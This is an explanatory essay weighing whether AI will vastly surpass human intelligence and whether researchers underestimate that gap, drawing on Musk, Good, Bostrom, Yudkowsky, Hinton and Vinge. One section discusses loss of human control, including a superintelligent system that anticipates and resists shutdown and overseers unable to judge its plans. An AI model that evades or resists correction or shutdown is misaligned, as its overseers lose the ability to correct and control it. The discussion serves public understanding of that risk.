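# Whether AI will vastly exceed human intelligence, and whether researchers underestimate the gap

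## What Musk claimed in 2019 and what the claim assumes

Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether machines could one day far exceed human intelligence. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, is probably the best-known person to say that they will. He said so on 29 August 2019 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in a conversation with Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

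Musk began by saying that the public underestimates AI because people picture it as "a smart human", when it will be "much smarter than the smartest human". He then compared people to chimpanzees, who do not really understand humans and see them as "strange aliens". Humans would be in roughly the same position with AI, and he thought even this comparison understated the gap: "if the difference is only that small, that would be amazing". These quotations have the same wording in Boreham and Ding's transcript for the Shanghai outlet SHINE, *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, and in Gilbert's Business Insider article, *Elon Musk says the difference between human intellect and AI is comparable*.

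Musk then said that the biggest mistake he saw AI researchers make was "assuming that they're intelligent". Many of them "cannot imagine something smarter than themselves", he said, but AI would be "vastly smarter". *Elon Musk and Jack Ma discuss AI at the World Artificial Intelligence* (GeekWire and Aamir, 2019) gives the remark in the same words as the SHINE transcript. When Ma replied that people can never make anything smarter than themselves, Musk disagreed and predicted that humans would be "surpassed in every single way".

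The published versions of the conversation differ, and two of the differences change the meaning. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), a lightly edited selection, omits the remark about researchers but keeps a later one about people in general assuming they are smart. Anyone who read only that version would think Musk was just teasing people in general, and would miss that he had also accused researchers of a specific error. CGTN (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster's English channel, ends the "every single way" prediction with the word "guaranteed". In Boreham and Ding's version, Musk immediately adds that the alternative is the end of civilization, so his guarantee applies only if civilization lasts.

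The format did not encourage precision either. The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) criticized the event, which was billed as a debate, for being mostly a series of meandering talks. Musk came closest to explaining what he meant by intelligence when he described AI as mastering problems with more and more "degrees of freedom", from checkers through chess and Go to reality itself. Ma distinguished being "clever", which comes from knowledge, from being "smart", which comes from experience. So the two men may have been arguing about different things, and testing Musk's position requires stating it more carefully than he did.

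### The gap claim and the underestimation claim

Musk made two claims. The first, the gap claim, is that AI will become far more intelligent than the smartest human. The second, the underestimation claim, is that AI researchers wrongly discount this gap because they cannot or will not imagine it. Musk combined the two when he told researchers that they are not intelligent "compared to AI", which assumes the gap and faults them for missing it.

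Whether researchers gave the gap claim too little weight depends on the evidence they had, not on whether the claim comes true. Suppose that a fair reading of the evidence in 2019 supported a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) that AI would eventually far exceed the best humans. A researcher who said 30 percent after looking at the evidence discounted nothing, even if AI does far exceed them decades later. Another researcher said 1 percent because the idea struck him as science fiction and an insult to his own abilities. He gave the claim far too little weight, for a bad reason, even if AI stalls a little above the best humans because of a technical problem that nobody foresaw in 2019.

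The two claims therefore call for different evidence. The capabilities AI systems turn out to have will settle the gap claim. The underestimation claim depends on what researchers believed, what they had good reason to believe at the time, and why they believed it. Even if every doubter were vain, their technical arguments could still be sound. Musk has also applied the diagnosis well beyond researchers. "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass," he complained in an interview for The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

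### What counts as superintelligence

The gap claim predates Musk. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). In August of that year, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk posted his hope that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to a larger one. Musk repeated the comparison in Shanghai.

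Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is now the usual one: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes systems that are only a little better than people and systems that excel in a single domain, such as chess programs. The definition concerns performance, so it leaves open whether the system is conscious or works like a brain. It also requires much more than human-level AI, which matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks.

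People do not always use "superintelligence" as strictly as Bostrom defines it. On 22 November 2026 Musk announced on the social network X that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about where a certain function equals zero. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, answered Musk that there is still no car that drives itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), which reported the exchange, noted that Musk's post neither identified the system he meant nor offered specific evidence. By Bostrom's definition LeCun has the stronger case, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands,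 would be an extraordinary result in one domain, and the definition requires far exceeding humans in nearly all of them. The two men were looking at uneven capability, in which a system can be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others that humans find no harder.

It is also unclear which humans the machine has to beat. Musk treats "smarter than any human" and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" as separate milestones, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos he placed them several years apart (NDTV, 2026). No one could design and build an airliner alone. It takes thousands of specialists who divide the work and draw on what earlier generations wrote down. An AI that surpassed the smartest living person at everything might still fall well short of what a whole scientific field works out together.

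Conversely, because software is easy to copy, a very large number of well-organized copies of a human-level system might get more done than humanity does, even if no single copy were smarter than a smart person. Bostrom's book calls this a collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, describes it as many smaller, interacting intellects that together do best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and that grow stronger when someone adds more intellects or organizes them better. The guide contrasts this with a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Musk's chimpanzee comparison points to quality, because no number of chimpanzees, working in parallel for any length of time, would produce a theory of gravity. The gap claim therefore takes the smartest single human as its standard, as Good did in 1965, and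 neither requires nor rules out a machine that outdoes everyone together.

### The five premises

Musk's position rests on five premises, most of which he left unspoken.

1. It is possible to compare human and machine intelligence on a common scale.
2. The best humans are far from the upper limit of intelligence.
3. AI would keep improving well past human level.
4. Much greater intelligence brings much greater ability to get things done.
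5. Researchers who doubt all this do so out of a failure of imagination or out of pride.

The claim needs a common scale because of the word "vastly". A machine that beat the best human at every task would be ahead however the tasks were weighted, but that would not show how large its lead was. Calling it vastly smarter, or as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, requires measuring that lead. While capabilities remain uneven, even the question of who is ahead depends on which tasks count most, and Musk and LeCun had no agreed way to weigh proving a theorem against learning to drive.

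A task's headroom is the room for improvement above the best humans, and some tasks have none. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence will play it better. Checkers also has a complete solution, as Musk mentioned in Shanghai, so a program that knows the solution cannot improve. The claim that AI will vastly exceed human intelligence assumes a great deal of headroom in the activities that matter most, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Whether these activities resemble checkers or something much more open is disputed.

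The claim also assumes that AI will improve well past the best humans. This depends on the previous premise, that there is room for improvement beyond them, but does not follow from it. Progress might level off near the human level because the methods stop producing gains, because each further step costs too much, or because people decide to stop. Good's feedback argument is the classic reason to expect progress to continue. Going past the best humans also requires AI to reach human level first, which some critics deny it will do.

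The fourth premise concerns the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a system can achieve in the world for a given increase in its intelligence. Bostrom (2009) makes the case for high returns in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, since their muscles and teeth are nothing special, and that brain power is arguably the main factor limiting how fast civilization develops. The returns would be lower if the main limits lay elsewhere, for instance in the time that experiments take or in the need for other people's consent.

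The premise about researchers combines a claim that they discount the gap with a claim about why they do, and either could be wrong separately. Readers can check the first against surveys and published forecasts, but the second concerns motives, which are much harder to establish. A researcher may doubt the gap because she finds one of the other premises weak, which is a reasoned objection even if it turns out to be wrong.

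The gap claim depends on the premises about a common scale, headroom and continued improvement. It doesn't depend on high returns to intelligence, because a machine could be vastly smarter than anyone and still be able to change the world only slowly. But without high returns, the chimpanzee comparison loses most of its force. The distance between humans and chimpanzees strikes people because humans built cities and now decide what happens to the forests.

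The claim that researchers underestimate the gap requires the premise about their motives to be true. As the invented case above shows, the first three premises need only have been plausible enough, on the evidence of the time, that a fair-minded researcher would have taken the gap seriously.

### Why the size of the gap bears on catastrophic risk

Musk said in Shanghai that AI would be vastly smarter than humans. He was not sure what to do about that, and said, "I hope they're nice". His fallback was for people to join AI if they could not beat it, using Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers. In another interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called AI an "existential threat" that humans could overcome only by merging with machines.

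The worry applies even if the machine is not hostile. To oversee an AI system, people have to understand what it is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and be able to correct it or switch it off. If the system is slightly better than its overseers, they can make up the difference with more people, more time, and tools that check its work piece by piece. But if it is as far ahead of them as they are of chimpanzees, they may be unable to tell a good plan from a harmful one, or to stop a system that has anticipated the attempt. The worry also depends on the premise about returns to intelligence, because a system that understood far more than its overseers but could do little with that understanding would be much less dangerous.

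Good saw the difficulty in 1965. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to the publisher's description of Bostrom's own book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would likewise depend on a superintelligence, though humans have the one advantage of making the first move. People who build these systems have since voiced the same concern. Alexandr Wang, who runs the technology company Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026), which reported the remark, notes that the figure is hypothetical.

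Musk now distinguishes between losing control of AI and suffering a catastrophe. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*, he told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in charge ten years from now, but that the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. If the gap claim is right, that outcome would depend largely on the goals the machines were built to pursue, because people could no longer count on correcting a mistake afterwards. Underestimating the gap would add to the danger, because researchers who do not expect a gap have little reason to prepare for it while they can still test their safeguards on systems they understand.

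## The case that AI will far surpass the smartest humans

The case for the gap claim predates Musk's remarks in Shanghai and is more detailed. Besides Bostrom, its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. They argue that human intelligence is not a natural stopping point, that computers are not bound by the physical limits on brains, and that digital systems can pool what they learn in ways people cannot.

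### Humans are not an endpoint

Musk disagreed with Ma about whether people can make anything smarter than themselves. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he points out that humans did not always exist and that early humans spent most of their time trying not to be eaten. He concludes, "We are not the last step in evolution." He also compares humans to a boot loader, because silicon circuits could not have evolved by themselves and biology had to come first. Hinton takes a similar view. Business Standard's *Open Intelligence* (2026) quotes him saying that humanity "is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

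Taken alone, this suggests only that something smarter than a human is possible. Bostrom gives a reason to think that humans rank low among possible minds. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he calls humans probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a niche they filled because they got there first. Evolution works in small steps, so the first species able to start such a civilization would have only just crossed that threshold, and its civilization would then develop too quickly for evolution to add much more intelligence. The first animals that flew were presumably poor fliers for the same reason. This is a good argument that humans are near the threshold, but it doesn't show how far intelligence can go beyond the human level.

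Yudkowsky made the best-known attempt to picture the room above human intelligence. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes a graph he draws in his lectures, in which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end of a long line, with the last two almost touching. It replaces the scale that everyday life suggests, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein because people deal socially only with other people. Yudkowsky writes that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, whereas the village idiot and a chimpanzee differ far more in brain design. A chimpanzee could not tell which of the two men was the genius. Bostrom presented much the same picture, with the physicist Ed Witten as an alternative to Einstein, in a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre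 on catastrophic risks.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of superhuman AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that the graph seemed wrong to him and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Hofstadter was one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, and the remark left him speechless. Yudkowsky attributed it to a cultural gap. He had known about the planet-sized brains of science fiction since he was twelve, and he expected to find those at the right-hand end. He concedes that this is generalizing from fictional evidence, but he still thinks science fiction helps people imagine a world unlike their own.

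The two men may have been measuring different things. Einstein and the village idiot are close in brain design, but Hofstadter has a point that they are far apart in what they could do. Einstein worked out general relativity, which the village idiot could probably never have followed. The anatomical argument would also put the chimpanzee next to Einstein, since chimpanzees have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. Evidently a modest change in design can make an enormous difference in ability. This weakens the graph, because distance in design is then a poor guide to distance in intelligence. But it supports the gap claim, because if the changes that separate human brains from those of chimpanzees were enough to bring physics and cities, another change of that size might bring something comparable.

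Yudkowsky's essay also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the graph. He writes that human brains are badly suited to science because they evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who deserves the meat. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper is hard for a person, even with trillions of synapses firing. He also calculates that if an important insight takes at most five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. This calculation is weak because the five minutes usually come after months of preparation and failed attempts. The multiplication example is stronger, because a pocket calculator does the same job with a tiny fraction of the brain's machinery. It shows that people fall far short of what is physically possible on at least one mental task, though whether research is similar remains an open question.

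Musk expected machines to move along Yudkowsky's line because computing has improved so quickly. Video games went from Pong, which was two rectangles and a square, to photorealistic worlds with millions of players in 40 or 50 years. He said that if one assumes "any rate of improvement at all", games will become indistinguishable from reality, and that even if progress slowed a thousandfold, 10,000 years is very short compared with the age of the universe. But continued improvement guarantees that AI will pass a given mark only if the steps do not shrink too quickly. A runner who covers half of the remaining distance every minute keeps advancing but never reaches the finishing line. Whether the steps in AI research will shrink that quickly is a separate dispute.

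### Faster and larger hardware

In the interview with Axios, Musk called it obvious that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin" as algorithms and hardware improve. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz), which is ten million times faster. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that link neurons, at no more than about 120 metres per second. Processors can communicate by light, which travels at 300 million metres per second in a vacuum, 2.5 million times faster. Nautilus notes that such comparisons go back to the mathematician John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*. In the talk transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom concluded from slightly rounder figures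 that the ultimate limit for machines lies "far outside the limits in biological tissue".

Signal speed matters partly because it limits how large a brain or machine can be without slowing communication between its parts. A signal moving at 120 metres per second takes just over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine's parts could in principle be spread over a whole region and still exchange signals as quickly as opposite ends of a human brain.

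Components ten million times faster than neurons would not necessarily make a machine think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain makes up for its slow components by using a vast number of them at once. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 100 trillion. If every connection did something useful 200 times a second, which is a generous assumption, the brain would carry out 20 quadrillion small operations each second. A single 2-gigahertz processor that performed one operation per cycle would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to carry out as many operations as the brain does in one second.

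Real computers avoid this by running very large numbers of processors in parallel, each of which can do many operations per cycle. The assumption about the brain is also an upper bound, because neurons usually fire well below their peak rate. Nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to reproduce the useful work of one connection, so the true ratio could differ from this one by several factors of ten. Most importantly, a fast machine needs a good program. Ten million times more cycles per second help little if the program wastes them, which is why computers beat people at arithmetic decades before they could hold a conversation.

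Brains are also limited in size and power. As Bostrom says, a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse or more. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which have to come from food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses five million times as much. But Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate* reports that when one nerve cell signals to another, the brain uses a millionth of the energy a digital computer uses for the equivalent operation. If that ratio held for every operation, 100 megawatts would support about as much signalling as five brains do. This isn't a forecast, because chips become more efficient with time and an AI system need not imitate nerve signals one by one. Still, computers' lower efficiency offsets much of their apparent advantage in power.

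The hardware argument gives good reason to believe that the limits on brains do not apply to machines, but it does not show how to build a mind that uses the extra capacity. Bostrom seems to accept this. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes his chapter as saying that nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic intelligence could be, but that one can be confident the synthetic kind can be much smarter.

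### Copying and sharing what a system has learned

Hinton's argument concerns the way digital systems learn. A neural network is a computer simulation of many simple, connected neurons, which he called "pretend neurons" in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. The network learns by changing these weights, and the basic problem is deciding whether each one should go up or down.

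Because a model's knowledge is in its weights, anyone with enough computers can make many identical copies. Each copy then trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change. The copies share these changes, and each applies the average. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. The copy trained on medical textbooks would raise it by 0.04 and the copy trained on law would raise it by 0.02, so both set it to 0.53. After the copies do this for every weight, each has learned something from data that only the other has seen. Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information each time.

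Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but can run exactly the same model on physically different machines. He contrasts them with low-power analog hardware, which, like a brain, makes use of the quirks of one particular device. People cannot copy what they know from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strengths of one person's connections would be useless in another person's head. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and the student has to rebuild it from them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put a person's overall information throughput at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, passing on a trillion bits would take over 3,000 years.

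When Hinton left Google in 2023, he compared chatbots to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns, in a BBC interview cited by Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*. He recalls in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* that he had always believed making digital AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realized that this sharing gave digital systems something "much better than our brains". He also says that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion, which suggests to him that backpropagation is a better way of getting knowledge into connections than the brain's. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how each weight should change. In the abstract for CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, he concludes that large-scale digital computation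 is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

That last step is the doubtful one. The argument explains how a machine could know more than any person, since one person cannot read everything and 10,000 copies can divide up the reading. But knowing more does not guarantee better reasoning. A student who absorbed every course at her university would be very well informed, and might still fail to solve a problem that her professors had failed to solve. She would probably have an advantage on problems that require combining ideas from distant fields. The size of that advantage in practice depends on how many hard problems are of that sort.

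OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?) disputes the argument on technical grounds, pointing out that today's large language models do not learn while people use them. Developers do almost all of the training before they release a version, and a chatbot that seems to learn during a conversation is only using stored text while its weights stay fixed. Copies may also change the same weight in opposite directions, and the same model does not always give exactly the same results on different hardware. These are fair objections to the idea that chatbots around the world instantly share each day's lessons, but they weaken the argument itself much less. Developers already train large models by giving different data to many copies and averaging the changes. This works despite tiny numerical differences and conflicting changes, although some of what the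 copies learned may cancel out. The sharing Hinton describes does happen, but mostly in training.

Musk made a cruder version of the argument in 2019. He said human speech carries a few hundred bits per second, or perhaps a few thousand "if you're going to be generous", while a computer can communicate at a trillion. To such a machine, he said, human speech would sound like whale song, and talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He offered this as a reason for Neuralink. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second makes the contrast even greater than he claimed.

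But a system can transmit data quickly without understanding any of it. A high-quality YouTube video streams at about 8 million bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, or 800,000 times the rate of human thought. Zheng and Meister also report that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, so for every bit that a person acts on, about 100 million arrive. Much of what the brain achieves is picking out the right one. Einstein could have dictated the equations of general relativity in a few minutes, but finding them took him years. A faster connection would have helped him share the equations only once he had found them. Musk's comparison is therefore evidence that machines could coordinate with one another far better than people can, but hardly any evidence about how well each of them would think.

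### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence describes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as matching an ordinary person's mental abilities at a far higher speed. Of the advantages above, better hardware leads most directly to the speed form and copying to the collective form.

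Software that thought exactly like a good human researcher but 100 times faster would do a century of thinking in a year. In pure mathematics, it could spend longer on one problem in that year than any human career lasts. The gain would be much smaller if it needed a laboratory. If a project takes the researcher nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, the software would finish the thinking in less than three days, but the experiments would still take three months, so the whole project would go only about four times faster. Bostrom foresees that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and suggests that it might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

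Ten thousand copies of such a researcher would together supply a million researcher-years of thought every calendar year, but they would speed up research by less than that figure implies. In the reading guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little faster than one. Extra copies also do not shorten work in which each step depends on the one before. The guide adds that groups of people benefit from having different knowledge and approaches. The copies would start with the same blind spots, and would have to specialize before they could correct each other.

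People disagree about how much extra thinking would produce, even when human scientists do it. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz wrote that he had counted significant advances on four lists, and that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By his guess, the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, which would mean that total output had not grown at all. He blamed organization, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments in his field were simple, and each of his own had been much harder than the last. PhilGoetz's account seems to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which this commenter doubted.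 PhilGoetz's counts were informal and unpublished, so they are weak evidence for either view. If organization is the bottleneck, AI copies that share what they learn might largely remove it. But if the remaining problems are just harder, a million researcher-years could bring many advances, though far fewer than simple multiplication would give.

Each copy would still think like a human researcher, no matter how many copies there were or how fast they ran. A chimpanzee whose brain ran 100 times faster would win more contests for food, but it would not invent algebra, because it cannot form the thoughts that algebra requires. Musk's comparison therefore needs the quality form. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Delivers Speech at WAIC in Shanghai* reports that Hinton used a gentler comparison in July 2025, saying that people would be like three-year-olds and AI agents like adults. It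 is gentler because a three-year-old, who cannot follow an adult's plans either, grows up to make similar ones.

Bostrom defines quality by what humans cannot do in practice, and for practical purposes it is different from speed. One might object that a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out every step of any computer program, and so could in principle solve whatever it solves. But Musk imagined a computer that performs many exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. At one operation per second, a person would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to work through one second of computation at a single exaflop. She would also understand none of it, because she would be acting as the hardware for someone else's thinking.

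The best reason to think that quality superintelligence is possible comes from the human brain. People see effortlessly because they have a specialized visual system, but they rely on slow general reasoning for mathematics and engineering because they evolved no special system for either. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind could have dedicated software as powerful as human vision in areas where people have none. Engineers could also edit such a mind easily and without destroying it, so they could try many designs and keep the ones that worked. This makes quality superintelligence plausible, though nobody has shown that there is an equivalent of vision for, say, theoretical physics. Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. Fast or numerous human-level researchers might therefore be enough to start with if they could find the better design, which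 is the idea behind recursive self-improvement.

Musk thought the history of AI already suggested that it would far surpass humans. He described AI as moving through problems with increasing degrees of freedom, each offering many orders of magnitude more possibilities than the one before. Checkers has an estimated 5 × 10^20 possible positions, chess around 10^44 and Go around 10^170. He placed reality last, as the problem with the most freedom, and expected AI to become able to completely simulate a person, or many people at once. Meanwhile, he said, people would keep the lead only in a "smaller and smaller corner of intellectual pursuits".

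The progression from checkers to chess to Go shows that a huge number of possibilities does not by itself stop a machine. But these games also have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Reality differs from them in these ways as well as in size. And even if no tasks remained that people do better than AI, AI would not necessarily be vastly better at any of them.

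Hinton's most recent version of the case is more careful on this point. Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот*, citing a report in Fortune, describes a 2026 talk in New York in which he said that AI will become much smarter than people and will soon overtake the best mathematicians. In closed systems with clear rules, such as mathematics, it can already propose hypotheses, test them and learn from its mistakes without new outside data. He allowed 20 years for "something like Einstein". That delay would be strange on Yudkowsky's graph, where a machine that passes the best mathematicians should pass Einstein at about the same time. It makes more sense if physics, unlike mathematics, needs evidence from the world that a machine cannot generate by playing against itself.

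## The case that researchers fail to imagine superhuman AI

AI researchers have had access to the arguments for a large gap for decades, and many still doubt there will be one. Musk said in Shanghai that this is because they cannot imagine something smarter than themselves. He could have meant that researchers are too proud to accept a smarter machine, or that they judge intelligence on a scale that contains only people. It may also be that nobody, including Musk, can imagine a mind much better than their own.

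### Pride

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the matter of pride when only a few computers existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to objections to the idea that machines can think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. He wrote that people seldom say this openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. In his view, they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this to be necessarily true, because then humans could not lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it.

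Musk said much the same on 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, when an audience member asked why he disagreed with the experts about AI. According to MedCity News (2018), he answered that self-described experts "define themselves by their intelligence" and "don't like the idea that a machine can be smarter than them". Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) also quotes his conclusion, "so they discount the idea", and The Drum (2018) reports that he called their view wishful thinking. MedCity News quotes him as saying that people in general are dumber than they think, while The Irish Times (2018) quotes him as saying that they are smarter than "we think they are". The MedCity version fits the rest of his answer better, but both versions include the same charge against the experts.

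Turing and Musk both thought that people who prize their intelligence have the most to lose from a machine that exceeds it, but they drew different conclusions. Turing shared the hope that machines cannot think, but considered it too flimsy an argument to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls. He did not treat the hope as evidence that machines can think, and went on to answer more substantial objections, such as those from mathematical logic and from consciousness. Musk said the experts were wrong because of pride, but other evidence is needed to show that they were wrong.

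He did offer some other evidence. According to Gonzalez, who reported on the same session, he answered that no expert predicted how fast AI would improve. His example was AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, which he said went from losing to reasonably good players to beating the best in the world in only six to nine months. This argument does not depend on experts lacking humility. He also said that AI is "capable of vastly more than almost anyone knows" (quoted in Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*), and that he was close enough to the cutting edge to see it. That would be good evidence if he had described what he saw, but without a description an audience cannot check it.

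Neither Turing nor Musk gave evidence that intellectuals feel this way. The charge fits Turing's opponents better than Musk's, because Turing's opponents denied that a machine could think at all. Researchers who spend their careers building thinking machines are unlikely to find that idea unbearable. They can also accept that machines will think and still doubt that machines will think vastly better than people.

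### A scale made of people

In Yudkowsky's explanation, researchers could underestimate superhuman AI without being vain. On the everyday scale that his graph was meant to replace, Einstein is at the top, which looks like the limit of intelligence. Similarly, someone who had spent his life on an island whose highest hill was 300 metres might badly underestimate mountains, imagining a very high one as 400 metres, even if he took no pride in his hill.

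In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky reports an observation by Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. Some academics who discuss transhumanism, the use of technology to take people beyond their natural limits, seem to place the enhanced "transhuman" between a college professor and Einstein. These academics accept that something beyond ordinary humans is possible, but still place it below a human who actually lived.

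Turing described a related habit among critics, who kept telling him that no machine would ever do things such as fall in love, have a sense of humour, or enjoy strawberries and cream, usually without giving any support. He thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for any purpose other than the one they were designed for. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A child may have met hundreds of people and still make this mistake if all of them were in England.

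Yudkowsky wanted to show how much a superintelligence could work out from very little data, and considered describing one that sits in a box and looks through a webcam. He expected readers to object that it would not know how to interpret a two-dimensional picture because nobody had told it how. Such readers would be giving a supposedly brilliant machine less credit than they would give themselves, since they would not think to apply even their own ingenuity to its problem. So he wrote instead about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades.

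This is a plausible account of how most people think about AI, but it fits researchers less well. Researchers know that programs have surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, so they know that human performance is not always the limit. Those who still expect AI progress to slow near the human level may have a technical reason, such as that AI systems learn mostly from what people have written.

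### Predicting a smarter mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and thought it limited what anyone could foresee. He said that writers who tried seriously to work out where technology was heading had noticed the problem first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away, but now it seemed so near that even stories about empires within the solar system would be set in a future they could not foresee.

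Researchers trying to imagine superhuman AI have the same difficulty as a novelist writing a character much cleverer than himself. The novelist can tell readers that the character is a genius, but he can't come up with a plan that only a genius would think of. Vinge expected the Singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who brought it about, and admitted that he had only analogies for what would come afterwards.

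He later made the claim more modest. In an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that he liked to speculate about what would follow, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to little more than saying that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

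The programmer Hal Finney concluded that people might foresee some simple things about a far superior mind while missing nearly everything it thought. He was responding to the analogy that superhuman minds will be to people as people are to insects, which seems to imply that people can know nothing about such minds. Yet insects do predict humans in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because humans sometimes try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding them.

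Yudkowsky used chess to work out what those things might be. Suppose a weak player plays the world champion. If she could predict his every move, she could play as well as he does. So she cannot predict all of them, but she can be very confident that he will win. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As an observer grows more confident in the program's strength, he becomes surer of the result but less sure of its next move. Anyone who writes a program to play better than he does cannot know in advance exactly how it will play.

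A player who can't predict her opponent's moves shouldn't expect to lose for that reason alone. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. The weak player can't predict those moves either, but she might well win. She expects to lose to the champion because she knows that he has beaten strong players before, that he is trying to win, and that chess leaves enough room for a better player to win. At noughts and crosses, she could hold him to a draw because the game leaves no such room.

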